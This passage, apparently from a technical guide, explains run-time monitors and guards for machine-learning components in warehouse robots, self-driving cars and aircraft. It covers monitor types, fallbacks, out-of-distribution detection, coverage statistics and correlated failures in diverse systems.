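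The robot's ordinary software stops it when the network detects a person within two metres. The robot can stop in that distance only if it has already slowed to about 1.6 m/s, and it slows only if the network has detected the person earlier. If the network misses someone, the robot is still moving at full speed when it is two metres away, so the guard cannot use the same two-metre rule.

The formula also assumes that the person stands still. The robot takes 2.3 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 3.45 metres in that time. For the robot to stop before they meet, the guard would have to act when they are 6.25 metres apart.

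A longer distance makes the robot stop more often for people who were never in danger. Suppose that 200 times a day a picker crosses ahead of the robot and would have cleared its path before it arrived, that these crossings are spread evenly between 2 and 10 metres ahead, and that each stop delays the robot by half a minute.

| Guard acts at | What the distance allows for | Needless stops per day | Time lost per day |
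|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 m | A person standing still | 20 | 10 minutes |
| 4 m | The same, with brakes that have lost three-eighths of their force | 50 | 25 minutes |
| 6.25 m | A person walking towards the robot, with good brakes | 106 | 53 minutes |

Needless stops can also reduce safety, because staff who lose an hour a day to them may look for a way to switch the scanner off. Bloomfield and colleagues add that a fallback which acts too often reduces confidence in the system's stability and may make the learned component less effective by restricting it too much.

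The owner can avoid some of the stops by limiting the speed instead of cutting the power. Solving the same formula for speed gives the fastest the robot may go at each distance:

v = √(a²t² + 2a(d − e)) − a·t.

This allows the full 2 m/s at 2.8 metres, about 1.6 m/s at 2 metres and 1 m/s at 1 metre. Many of the full stops then become brief slowdowns.

The guard also needs a rule for returning control. If it stopped the robot at 2.8 metres and released it at the same distance, small errors in the scanner's readings could make the robot brake and restart several times a second. Control engineers call this *chattering*, and Nagarajan and colleagues say designers must deal with it. A common solution is to restart the robot only at a longer distance, such as 3.5 metres.

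If a person steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead of a robot travelling at 2 m/s, no threshold will stop the robot in time, because it is already going too fast when the scanner first detects the person. In aisles where this can happen, the owner has to limit the speed to 1 m/s in advance.

### Three kinds of monitor

Adelard sorts monitors for learned components by whether they watch the surroundings, the component's internal state or its outputs.

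**Environment monitors** check that the component is still within its operational design domain (ODD). The simplest use ordinary instruments, such as the warehouse's light sensor. But that sensor cannot detect whether a particular image is clear enough for the network, and Adelard says that checking this may be infeasible with current technology. The owner can instead narrow the ODD to conditions that an instrument can test. At the extreme, the owner could allow only inputs on which the component has already passed a test, but that would waste its ability to handle new ones.

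**Health monitors** check for signs of trouble inside the component, such as unusual activity in the network or a low confidence score. Adelard warns against treating such a score as a probability or using it to calculate reliability. The score usually comes from the component itself or depends on its outputs, so the monitor shares many of the component's weaknesses.

Some health monitors work from outside the network. Bloomfield and colleagues describe one that makes small changes to the most influential parts of an input and counts how often the answer stays the same. An answer that changes easily deserves less confidence. The method can miss errors on unfamiliar objects, because the network may give the same wrong answer to every altered version of the image. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommend using it only alongside other guards.

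**Behaviour monitors** check the outputs, or their effects, against limits that engineers know to be safe, such as the robot's speed limit. These monitors can miss erratic behaviour that stays within the limits. If the speed software proposed 0.5 m/s and 1.9 m/s in alternate cycles, each command would pass, although something was clearly wrong. A second limit, on how quickly the speed may change, would catch this.

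The categories overlap. A geofence, for example, restricts what a vehicle does and also keeps it in surroundings its makers prepared it for. Adelard considers components that plan long sequences of actions a harder problem, because nobody can say beforehand which sequences are safe. A monitor can therefore react only once the system's state becomes dangerous, which leaves the fallback less time to act.

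Behaviour monitors work best when conventional instruments can measure the approach to danger. Suppose a learned autopilot flies a small fixed-wing drone. The drone *stalls*, losing much of its lift, if its wings meet the air at too steep an angle, which happens when it flies too slowly for the lift it needs. In level flight this drone stalls below 15 m/s. In a turn at constant height the wings have to produce more lift, and the stall speed becomes

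15/√(cos φ) m/s,

where φ is the bank angle. At a bank of 60 degrees the drone stalls below about 21 m/s.

The guard needs only the airspeed and the bank angle, which ordinary instruments supply. With a margin of 20%, it would act below 18 m/s in level flight and below about 25 m/s in the steep turn. It would then level the wings, lower the nose and add power. Engineers can design and test the guard without knowing why the autopilot flew too slowly. A self-driving car has no comparable instrument for detecting that a pedestrian is about to step into the road.

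### The operational envelope

Adelard uses two regions to describe the limits that a monitor enforces. The *safe region* is where the system cannot cause harm, and engineers find the region's edges through hazard analysis. The *effective region* is where the component performs well, according to its supplier's specifications and tests. The *operational envelope*, the system's normal working conditions, should lie inside both.

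For the robot, the safe region is every combination of speed and clear distance from which it can stop. The effective region might be the well-lit aisles where the supplier tested the network. The operational envelope excludes conditions that fall in only one of these regions. A robot moving slowly through a dark storeroom would be safe but ineffective, since it would keep stopping for obstacles that the network should have helped it avoid. At 3 m/s in a bright aisle, the network might perform well, but the robot would be going too fast to stop for anything the network missed.

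A system can leave the envelope without failing. For example, if one lamp goes out but the robot is still safe and effective, the robot can carry on until it reaches the next lamp. Adelard wants the monitor to intervene when either safety or effectiveness is at risk.

The effective region is usually harder to define than the safe region, because a network's errors may be scattered throughout the area where tests suggest it works. The safe region does not have this problem if its limits come from speeds and distances. The safety case should therefore rely on the safe region, and the owner can use the effective region to estimate how useful the robot will be.

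Tighter limits are easier to check, but they remove some of the benefit of using a learned component. At 0.5 m/s, the robot's guard would only have to act when an obstacle was less than half a metre away. The scanner could then handle nearly every encounter, but journeys would take four times as long and the network would rarely be needed. Adelard treats this conflict as the central difficulty in designing the monitor.

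Sometimes a conventional program can check a finished proposal before anyone acts on it. The machine-learning component can then search for proposals without restriction. Adelard's examples are part designs produced by a model, which engineers can simulate, and a planned sequence of actions, which can be tried first on a *digital twin*, a software copy of the plant. The component may fail most of the time and still be useful if the check reliably picks out the good proposals. Sha's sorting program works the same way.

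Another option is to put a gentler guard in front of the crude one. Bloomfield and Rushby write that nuclear plants usually have an operational control system that runs the plant and a limitation system that intervenes to keep it within safe limits without stopping it. A separate, highly assured shutdown system stops the plant if neither is enough. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system, but the limitation system makes expensive emergency shutdowns rarer.

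A similar arrangement has been suggested for self-driving cars. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency guard, which cannot recognise boxes, would brake hard at the last moment. An intermediate safety system with its own learned perception could have changed lanes earlier. Nobody can fully assure this system, but it only has to make emergency braking rare enough to be tolerable.

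Bloomfield and Rushby also propose different emergency guards for different kinds of driving. Forward-looking radar with emergency braking might suit heavy traffic. On a motorway, cameras that look further ahead could trigger the car to slow down instead. A separate detector would have to recognise the conditions and choose the right guard, and it would need assurance too. They think this detection might be simple enough to do without machine learning.

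### When stopping is not safe

The robot's fallback is easy to design because a stationary robot is harmless. An aircraft can't safely stop in flight, so its guard needs a fallback that keeps it in the air, and must switch to it while the aircraft is still high enough for the fallback to work.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on US Air Force F-16 fighters is a guard of this kind. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map, and takes control and pulls up when a crash is imminent. It protects against mistakes by human pilots, who may be disoriented or unconscious. It was not designed to guard a learned component, but ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as a worked example of run-time assurance.

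Some simplified arithmetic shows how the timing works. Suppose an aircraft dives at an angle γ and a speed v, takes t seconds to roll upright, and then curves upwards with an acceleration a at right angles to its path. Before it levels out, it loses a height of

v·t·sin γ + (v²/a)(1 − cos γ).

If the aircraft is in a 30-degree dive at 200 m/s, takes one second to roll upright and then pulls up at 40 m/s², it loses about 234 metres of height. In a 60-degree dive it loses about 673 metres. A guard with a fixed minimum height of 300 metres would therefore act too late in the steep dive and needlessly early in the shallow one. The threshold has to change with the state of the aircraft, just as the robot's stopping distance changes with its speed.

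Fenn and colleagues consider the evidence that run-time assurance works in aviation compelling. This evidence supports using run-time assurance with a learned autopilot to prevent the aircraft from flying into the ground, because the guard can rely on position, speed and a map no matter who or what is flying. It gives much weaker support for using a guard against hazards that the guard would need machine learning to detect.

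If no fallback can keep the aircraft flying, designers may choose the least harmful way to end the flight. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center study of cargo drones that fly low over unpopulated land. If a drone crosses its geofence, the guard terminates the flight before the drone reaches a populated area. The operator may lose the drone, but people on the ground are unlikely to be hurt.

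Another design in the same paper has two fallbacks for an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. An assured recovery function takes over first. The pilot can then disengage the autopilot or take the controls directly, but this second fallback depends on the pilot being ready to fly.

Even on the ground, shutting down or pulling over may not make a system safe. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a complete nuclear shutdown can require expert operators as well as automatic equipment, citing the Fukushima accident. They also describe a Cruise self-driving car in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian for several yards after a human-driven car had thrown the victim under the Cruise car's wheels. The Cruise car was trying to pull over, which is normally a sensible fallback after a collision, but with someone underneath, the safe action was to stay where it was.

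Engineers have to check the fallback in every condition where the component may operate. In a procedure set out by Nagarajan and colleagues, designers consider each operating point, such as a combination of speed and height, and look for a monitor that can detect misbehaviour there and a fallback that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, they have to build one or prohibit operation at that point. For example, a drone with no safe way to end its flight over a city would have to fly around it.

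## What can a monitor check when the right answer is unknown?

The warehouse robot's laser scanner makes a good guard because it does not have to recognise people. If the owner wants the robot to pass within half a metre of racks but stay two metres from people, the guard has to distinguish people from racks, which is the task the owner bought the neural network to do.

Bloomfield and Rushby call a system *assuredly guarded* if its guards use no machine learning, which lets engineers assure them by conventional means. They call a system *unassuredly guarded* if the guard itself depends on learned perception.

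Designers can end up with the weaker arrangement even if they carefully verify the guard's own code. A self-driving car's perception network builds a *world model*, a record of what is around the car and where, and the guard checks each planned movement against that record. If the network has missed a pedestrian, the record shows an empty road and the guard approves the movement. Bloomfield and Rushby note this weakness in two published safety functions for cars, one of which checks planned paths against Chinese traffic law.

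A monitor for learned perception cannot compare an answer with the truth, so it can only look for signs that often accompany a wrong answer, such as an unusual image, a low confidence score, a physically impossible movement or a disagreement with another sensor.

### Images unlike the training data

Networks usually do well on inputs that resemble their training data and worse on *out-of-distribution* inputs, which don't. Many monitors try to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

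Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe one such monitor in full. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that a Swedish research project built and ran only in a driving simulator. It works on a country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian in view. A radar reports an object ahead, and conventional software calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, a network called YOLOv5, which locates objects in images, looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, checks whether the image looks familiar:

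1. Before use, the developers train the autoencoder on the same simulated images as the pedestrian detector. It squeezes each image into 1,024 numbers, about a thirtieth of the original amount, and tries to rebuild the image from them.
2. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. With so few numbers to work from, the autoencoder learns to rebuild only the sort of image it has met before.
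3. On the road, the autoencoder rebuilds each new image. The software subtracts the two versions pixel by pixel, squares the differences and averages them. The result is the *reconstruction error*.
4. If the error is above 0.004, the software treats the image as unfamiliar and the car does not brake.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.004 means that a typical pixel is off by about 6% of the full range.

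The monitor stops the car from braking automatically when an image is unfamiliar. The developers added it to prevent *ghost braking*, in which the car brakes hard for something like a traffic cone. Their hazard analysis rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, but the driver can still brake for a pedestrian and can do almost nothing about a car that brakes by itself.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. If it is too low, the monitor rejects real pedestrians in slightly unusual images, and the car drives on. If it is too high, the monitor accepts cones, and the car brakes unnecessarily. In the warehouse the consequences would be reversed, because the robot would stop for an unfamiliar image. A false alarm would delay work, and a missed warning could lead to an injury. SMIRK's developers chose a threshold that rejected about as many validation images as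 there were known outliers among them, but the rejected images need not be those outliers.

Two further rules show how little the developers could rely on the monitor. They switched it off for objects closer than 10 metres, which is half a second away at top speed, because its results at that range were too unreliable. Once the monitor rejects an object, later images cannot reverse the decision, so a single false alarm about a pedestrian at 70 metres would cancel the braking for that pedestrian altogether.

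Borg and colleagues required the pedestrian detector to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and to produce at most one false detection per thousand images. In 99% of five-image sequences, it had to detect the pedestrian in at least four images. These targets suit a system that assists an attentive driver but are far looser than the warehouse robot's one miss in 1.76 million crossings. The unfamiliar objects in the trials were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders crossing a simulated road. A monitor that rejects these shapes may still accept a real animal such as a deer, and Borg and colleagues count the limited validity of such artificial counter-examples among their main lessons.

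### An unfamiliar image can get a right answer

A monitor can detect unfamiliar images perfectly and still let wrong answers through, because a network can also be wrong about images that resemble its training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, distinguish inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that the network gets right, which they call the *model scope*. The two sets overlap, but the model scope can also include unfamiliar images.

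In one experiment, a network sorted small photographs into classes such as cat, truck and ship. It classified 93.7% of the original photographs correctly. When the researchers brightened the images in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Nobody can say at which step the photographs became out-of-distribution. A monitor that rejected every image at the first step would discard about four right answers for each wrong one.

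The researchers then asked how much safety a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would provide. They could simulate one because they knew which test images came from outside the training distribution. They combined 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two kinds of network. In most of these tests, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It did best on kinds of object the network had never learned, and worse on blurred or brightened images and on *adversarial examples*, which are images altered slightly to mislead the network.

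In everyday operation, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images could miss a much larger share of the network's errors. Suppose one crossing in 1,000 in the warehouse looks unfamiliar, and the network misses half of the people at those crossings and one person in 1,000 at familiar ones. In a million crossings, it misses 500 people in unfamiliar images and 999 in familiar ones, so the detector would catch only a third of the misses.

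Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the wrong answers they catch. The ranking of monitors changed when they switched measures. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, adopts the same standard.

They also found an easy way to improve a monitor slightly. Developers normally fit a monitor to all the training images, including those that the trained network still gets wrong. When the researchers left those out, one type of monitor caught 77% of errors on average, up from 75%, with hardly any more false alarms. This also shows how closely such a monitor depends on one particular network. If the robot's owner retrains the network to detect dark coats, the network will make different errors, and the owner will have to fit and test the monitor again.

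### Confidence scores

A classifier first produces a raw score *z* for each possible answer. It then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p₁ = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …).

A classifier converts its raw scores into probabilities, the largest of which is the *confidence score*. If the raw scores are 5 for "rack" and 1 for "person", the confidence in "rack" is 98%. A monitor that rejects predictions with low confidence needs no extra sensor and almost no extra computing, which explains its popularity.

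Adelard warns against treating scores as probabilities, and the warning applies even to a score of 98%. The scores look like probabilities because the formula makes them add up to one, whatever the image contains. A network whose only classes are racks and people divides the whole amount between them even when the camera is pointing at a fork-lift truck. To read 98% as a probability, the owner would have to show that answers with that score are right 98% of the time in the conditions of use. A change in lighting can alter how often they are right.

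Developers find a cut-off by experiment. SMIRK accepts detections that score above 0.448, a cut-off its developers chose to limit false detections to one per thousand images. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used a smaller version of the same network to find runways and set the cut-off at 0.695 as a compromise between false and missed detections.

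A more basic weakness of confidence scores is that a monitor can check them only for detections the network reports. The dangerous error for the warehouse robot is a missed person, and a missed person has no reported detection to check. The owner can lower the cut-off to catch some of the people missed, but the robot will then also stop for shadows. It will still miss anyone for whom the network produces no detection, even a low-scoring one.

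Other monitors examine the network's internal activity instead of its final score. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that records the patterns of active neurons that training images produce, and warns when a new image produces a pattern outside that record. On a network that reads traffic signs, it flagged 4.58% of images, and the network was wrong on 54.54% of those. Such warnings are useful, but the figures hold only while conditions stay the same as in development, and they do not count wrong answers that came with a familiar pattern.

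### Agreement over time and with physics

A monitor may be able to spot a wrong answer by comparing it with the answers just before it. One example is the network that helps steer a taxiing unmanned aircraft in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020). From each image taken by a camera on the wing, the network estimates the *cross-track error*, the distance from the runway's centreline, and the *heading error*, the angle between the aircraft and the centreline. A conventional controller turns these two numbers into steering commands. The network has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable weights. TaxiNet, a similar network in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), estimates the same two numbers with only 24 layers.

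Simple geometry connects the two estimates. An aircraft moving at speed v with a heading error θ drifts sideways at

v sin θ.

An aircraft moving at 10 m/s and heading 3 degrees away from the centreline drifts sideways at about half a metre per second, or 5 centimetres between images taken a tenth of a second apart. If the network's estimate of the cross-track error jumps from 0.5 to 2.5 metres between two such images, at least one estimate is wrong. The monitor cannot identify which, but it can slow the aircraft until the estimates settle.

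A similar check might have helped the Uber car in Arizona, whose label for the woman ahead kept changing. A program that counted the changes could have slowed the car without identifying her correctly. SMIRK also has a simple plausibility check, a set of rules that rejects impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air, before the car brakes.

These checks miss steady errors. Suppose a straight tar seam runs two metres to the right of the centreline, and the taxiing network mistakes it for the centreline. Each estimate follows smoothly from the last and agrees with the aircraft's speed and heading, and the controller steers the aircraft two metres off the line. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists hidden or obscured centreline markings among the causes that could take a taxiing aircraft beyond its permitted offset and then off the side of the runway.

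Developers can search in advance for conditions in which a network fails. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to search automatically for failures in an experimental Boeing system. They found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline, and some in which it left the runway. Retraining the network using these findings removed several of the failures. If a conventional instrument can detect the conditions that remain, the owner can exclude them from the operational design domain (ODD).

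Engineers have also combined such networks with the run-time assurance that aviation uses for other complex software. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites 2020 work by Cofer, Amundson and colleagues on a learning-based taxiing system, and a 2022 flight test of a collision-avoidance network.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest building the comparison over time into perception. The system would use its world model to predict what the sensors will report next and treat a large difference as a surprise. If a car ahead suddenly disappears, the system could change lanes on the assumption that an undetected vehicle is hiding it. They acknowledge that a consistent blind spot would defeat this method too. A system that cannot see a white truck against clouds would neither predict nor detect one, so it would register no surprise before the collision.

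### A second sensor or a second model

A monitor can catch a steady error more easily if it uses a source of information that does not share the error's cause. Satellite positioning would show that the taxiing aircraft was two metres off the line, even if the camera mistook the tar seam for the line. Radar and *lidar*, which measures distance with laser light, can still detect an obstacle in the dark.

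The designer has to decide what happens when two sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one person in 100, and their misses are unrelated. If a robot stops when either sensor reports a person, it misses only one person in 10,000, but it also stops for the false alarms of both. If it stops only when both sensors report a person, it has fewer false alarms but misses about one person in 50. SMIRK requires agreement. Its software checks the camera image only after the radar has reported an object, so it misses any pedestrian the radar misses.

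The Uber car combined data from cameras, radar and lidar using a scheme that prioritized different sensors at different times. This made the car's labels change more often and wasted much of the information from the extra sensors.

Instead of a second sensor, the owner might add a second network that uses the same camera but has a different design and training data. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that such ensembles are generally more reliable than their members, but common-cause failures can cancel the gain. Researchers have made adversarial patterns that disrupt any image classifier. If the car uses one network and its guard uses the other, a disagreement also doesn't show which is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to have the different perception systems contribute to one shared world model, but they rate the result as only "weakly assured".

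The guard's model could at least have a simpler task. The main system has to distinguish cyclists from pedestrians to predict where they will go. The guard could draw an oversized box around every object, without classifying it, and keep the car out of the boxes. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that such a model would be more trustworthy, but think this would be difficult to demonstrate with current methods.

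### Three monitors on a runway detector

The 2026 runway experiment by Dario and colleagues gives more recent figures than SMIRK and measures several checks on the same images. The network marks the runway in pictures taken from an aircraft approaching to land. The researchers counted an image as wrong unless the overlap between the marked area and the true one was at least 70% of their combined area. By that strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated images, which showed 79 runways that were not in its training data.

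The system has three monitors. The operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares the aircraft's position and angles with the permitted approach path, using data that satellite positioning and motion sensors would supply. It does not check the weather, because the images came without weather data. The unfamiliar-image monitor measures four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, variety of detail and number of edges. It rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. The internal monitor compares values inside the network with their range during correct detections in training.

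The table scales the results to 1,000 images, of which the network gets 202 wrong. The last column shows how many of these 202 a monitor would catch if it rejected the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Wrong images accepted | Right images rejected | Caught by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 41 |
| Unfamiliar image | 41 | 161 | 150 | 39 |
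| Internal | 40 | 162 | 66 | 21 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 82 |

Together the monitors caught nearly half the errors, and Dario and colleagues stress that the three complement each other. But the ODD monitor and the unfamiliar-image monitor did little better than random rejection, while the internal monitor caught almost twice as many errors as random rejection would. The network was still wrong on about 18% of the images that all three accepted.

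The strongest evidence for detecting unfamiliar images comes from a second test, in which the researchers damaged the same images with blur, fog, noise and extra brightness. With severe defocus, the network was wrong on 61.6% of images, and the unfamiliar-image monitor let none of those errors through. With medium extra brightness, the monitor reduced errors from 45.1% of images to 0.5%. It did this by rejecting nearly every image, including 98% of the brightened ones. Under the mildest noise, it rejected almost every image, although the network was correct on about two-thirds of them.

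A high rejection rate is acceptable for a monitor meant to recognise a failed camera because, as Dario and colleagues argue, such damage is rare. But the monitor did not recognise every kind of damage. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 386 images in 1,000, and the monitor rejected only 60 of those 386. In total it rejected about as many images as it had when they were undamaged, so the blur had apparently left the four properties within their normal range.

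The internal monitor was the best of the three on undamaged images but failed badly on noisy ones. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 816 images in 1,000, and the internal monitor rejected only 47 of those. The noise also disrupts the network's internal values, which this monitor relies on. Dario and colleagues therefore run the unfamiliar-image monitor first and use the internal monitor on the images that remain.

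The paper concludes that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems. In a safety case, the results support the claim that a detector of unfamiliar images can recognise some kinds of badly degraded camera picture, but not that it will catch the network's ordinary mistakes.

### Very small operating domains

Bloomfield and Rushby propose making the guard's task smaller. They define a *micro-ODD* as a set of conditions narrow enough for one conventionally engineered guard to recognise danger and respond suitably. Their radar guard for heavy traffic and their longer-range camera guard for motorways would each have its own micro-ODD.

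A micro-ODD, unlike an ordinary ODD, is based on what a particular guard can detect and do, so its boundaries may not match any familiar division of roads or places. The learned system still drives everywhere in its ODD, and only the guard changes between micro-ODDs. This addresses the main complaint against simple guards, that one guard for all conditions will act too late in some and raise false alarms in others.

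The warehouse owner could divide the floor into three zones:

- **Narrow aisles.** People may step out from behind a rack, so the guard limits the robot to 1 m/s and stops it for anything the scanner detects a metre ahead.
- **Open floor.** The scanner has a long, clear view. The guard allows 2 m/s and acts at 6.25 metres, because people may be walking towards the robot.
- **Fenced lane.** A locked gate keeps pickers out. The guard allows 3 m/s and only has to check that the gate is shut.

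The guard does not have to recognise a person in any of these zones. However, this design requires a new component, the selector, which decides which guard applies. In the warehouse, the selector could read magnetic strips in the floor. If it missed the strip at the end of the fenced lane, the robot would come out among the pickers at 3 m/s with a guard that was still monitoring a gate. The selector therefore needs as much assurance as the guards, and it should choose the strictest rule whenever the zone is uncertain.

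The selector's task is easy in a warehouse, where the owner can put strips in the floor. It is harder on a public road, because conditions can change in the same place. After an accident on a motorway, for example, people may be walking between stationary cars, but a selector that relied on a map would still choose the motorway guard.

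## How much risk does a guard remove?

A guard removes only the failures it catches in time. If a learned component fails dangerously with probability *p* on each demand, and the guard's *coverage*, the share of those failures that it catches in time, is *c*, the probability of a dangerous failure that nothing stops is

p × (1 − c).

A *demand* is an occasion on which the component has to be right, such as a picker crossing the robot's path. The words "in time" are essential to the definition. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, count a car's safety monitor as having failed if it does not detect an obstacle, or if it detects the obstacle and brakes but the car still crashes.

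If the robot's network misses one person in 1,000 and the laser scanner catches 99% of those misses, the two together miss one person in 100,000.

The 99% has to refer to the crossings at which the network failed. A scanner that detects 99% of all pickers may detect far fewer of the ones the network misses, because the same conditions can defeat both. Suppose a tenth of the network's misses happen in fog that rolls out of a cold store when its doors open, and the fog also blinds the scanner. In a million crossings:

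| Conditions | Missed by the network | Missed by the scanner as well |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 900 | 9 |
| Fog | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 109 |

The result is about 109 unhandled misses per million crossings, eleven times as many as before, and the coverage is 89.1%. Fog causes a common-cause failure here, which accounts for nearly all the remaining risk. A scanner that caught 99.99% of the misses in clear air would reduce the total only to about 100. A cheap humidity sensor that reliably stopped the robots in fog would reduce it to 9.

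### Proving coverage on real failures

A scanner that missed 1% of the network's failures would have only a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row. So if the scanner catches 300 in a row, the owner can claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1%. At one failure per 1,000 crossings, those 300 failures take about 300,000 crossings, or four months' work for a hundred pickers. If the scanner misses one failure during the trial, the owner needs about 470 failures instead of 300. To claim that the scanner catches 99.9% of failures, the owner needs 3,000 failures and three million crossings.

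The owner could instead ignore coverage and test the complete robot. Showing directly that at most one crossing in 100,000 ends in an unhandled miss would also take about 300,000 crossings, so measuring coverage saves no testing if the owner has to wait for the network to fail naturally. Measuring coverage takes even longer with a better network, because a network that fails once in 10,000 crossings would take three million crossings to produce 300 failures.

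The owner also needs a way to detect the network's failures without relying on the scanner. If the robot's log records a miss only when the scanner finds a person the network did not report, it leaves out everyone both devices missed. The log will therefore show 100% coverage however bad the scanner is. Staff could instead review video from overhead cameras, or the pickers could wear radio tags.

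### Can injected failures stand in for real ones?

To save time, the owner could delete the network's detections and see whether the scanner stops the robot. A test team could do this 300 times in a few days, using dummies in place of people. The trial would show whether the scanner and brakes work when the network reports nobody, but it would leave out whatever makes the network fail in real use. If the team ran every trial in clear air, it would measure 99% coverage without finding out how well the scanner works in fog.

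*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) sets two conditions for a valid statistical test. Each kind of case must come up as often in the test as in real operation, and the testers must have a sound way of judging each result. Any doubt about either condition must be included in the estimated probability of failure. Injected failures rarely meet the first condition, because the testers choose them.

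Injection is more useful if the team recreates the causes of failure, such as fog, dim light or dark coats, and records coverage separately for each. The owner can then weight the results by how often each cause occurs among real failures. With a scanner that misses 1% in clear air and everything in fog, the weights matter a great deal:

- If 1% of the network's failures happen in fog, the scanner misses about 2% of all failures.
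- If 10% do, it misses about 11%.
- If 30% do, it misses about 31%.

The weights still have to come from real failures, though fewer than 300 may be enough. If 10 of the first 100 happen in fog, the true share probably lies between 5% and 18%. A more serious limitation is that injection can't include causes nobody has thought of.

A simulator partly solves this. Terrosi and colleagues let a simulated car drive until it crashed, recorded the drive, and replayed it with the monitor switched on. The car's own controller produced the failures, so the researchers did not have to think of them. The method can still find only causes of failure that the simulator reproduces.

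### Why two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

If the network and the scanner each miss one person in 1,000 when tested separately, both will miss the same person once in a million crossings only if they fail independently. Two devices can fail together even when neither affects the other.

Suppose 1% of crossings are difficult, and at those each device misses one person in 10. At the other 99%, each misses one in 10,000, and within each group the two devices' misses are independent. Overall, each device misses about one person in 910, so multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss once in 828,000 crossings. The true rate is about once in 10,000, and nearly all the joint misses happen at the difficult crossings. A miss by one device is evidence that the crossing is difficult, which makes a miss by the other more likely.

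Littlewood and Rushby cite earlier work that puts this into a formula. The probability that both channels fail is

p_A × p_B + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the two channels find the same demands difficult. It could be negative if, for example, a camera failed in the dark and a laser scanner failed in dust. Engineers usually don't know its value and cannot easily estimate it.

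The best-known evidence comes from conventional software. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions together and taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program was for a simplified anti-missile system and decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran every version on the same million inputs and compared the answers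 with those of a program they had checked thoroughly.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But as many as eight programs failed on the same input. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on the experiment and a recent repeat.

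The repeat, by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, used 69 programs that AI coding agents from five vendors had written from the same specification. By the blog's calculation, independence would have produced 6 joint failures among the Pascal programs, 57 among the Python ones and 6 among the Rust ones. The actual numbers were 426, 424 and 424. The agents' programs seem to have failed less often than the students' did, but their joint failures were still about seven times the expected number in Python and about 70 times in Pascal and Rust, compared with about ten times for the students' programs.

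Neither experiment tested neural networks, but both suggest caution about a second network, because two networks trained on the same labelled images have roughly the same specification. According to The Shape of Code, there is no known published study of how much the programs' shared specification contributed to their shared mistakes.

Different versions may still be worth having. Littlewood and Rushby report that the benefit in Knight and Leveson's experiments was considerable on average, and that the diverse flight-control software in Airbus aircraft has been in service for a long time with apparently no critical failure. But the owner cannot work out from an average benefit how often one particular pair of devices will fail together.

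### When the guard may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which multiplication is allowed. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults. It was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might be able to argue that its design has no dangerous faults.

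A channel is *perfect* in this sense if it will never fail dangerously, however long it operates. Nobody can be certain of that, so assessors give a probability that the channel is imperfect. The argument then has three steps:

1. The whole system fails on a demand only if the complex channel A fails and the simple channel B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, the assessors assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
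3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. It doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so it says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand.

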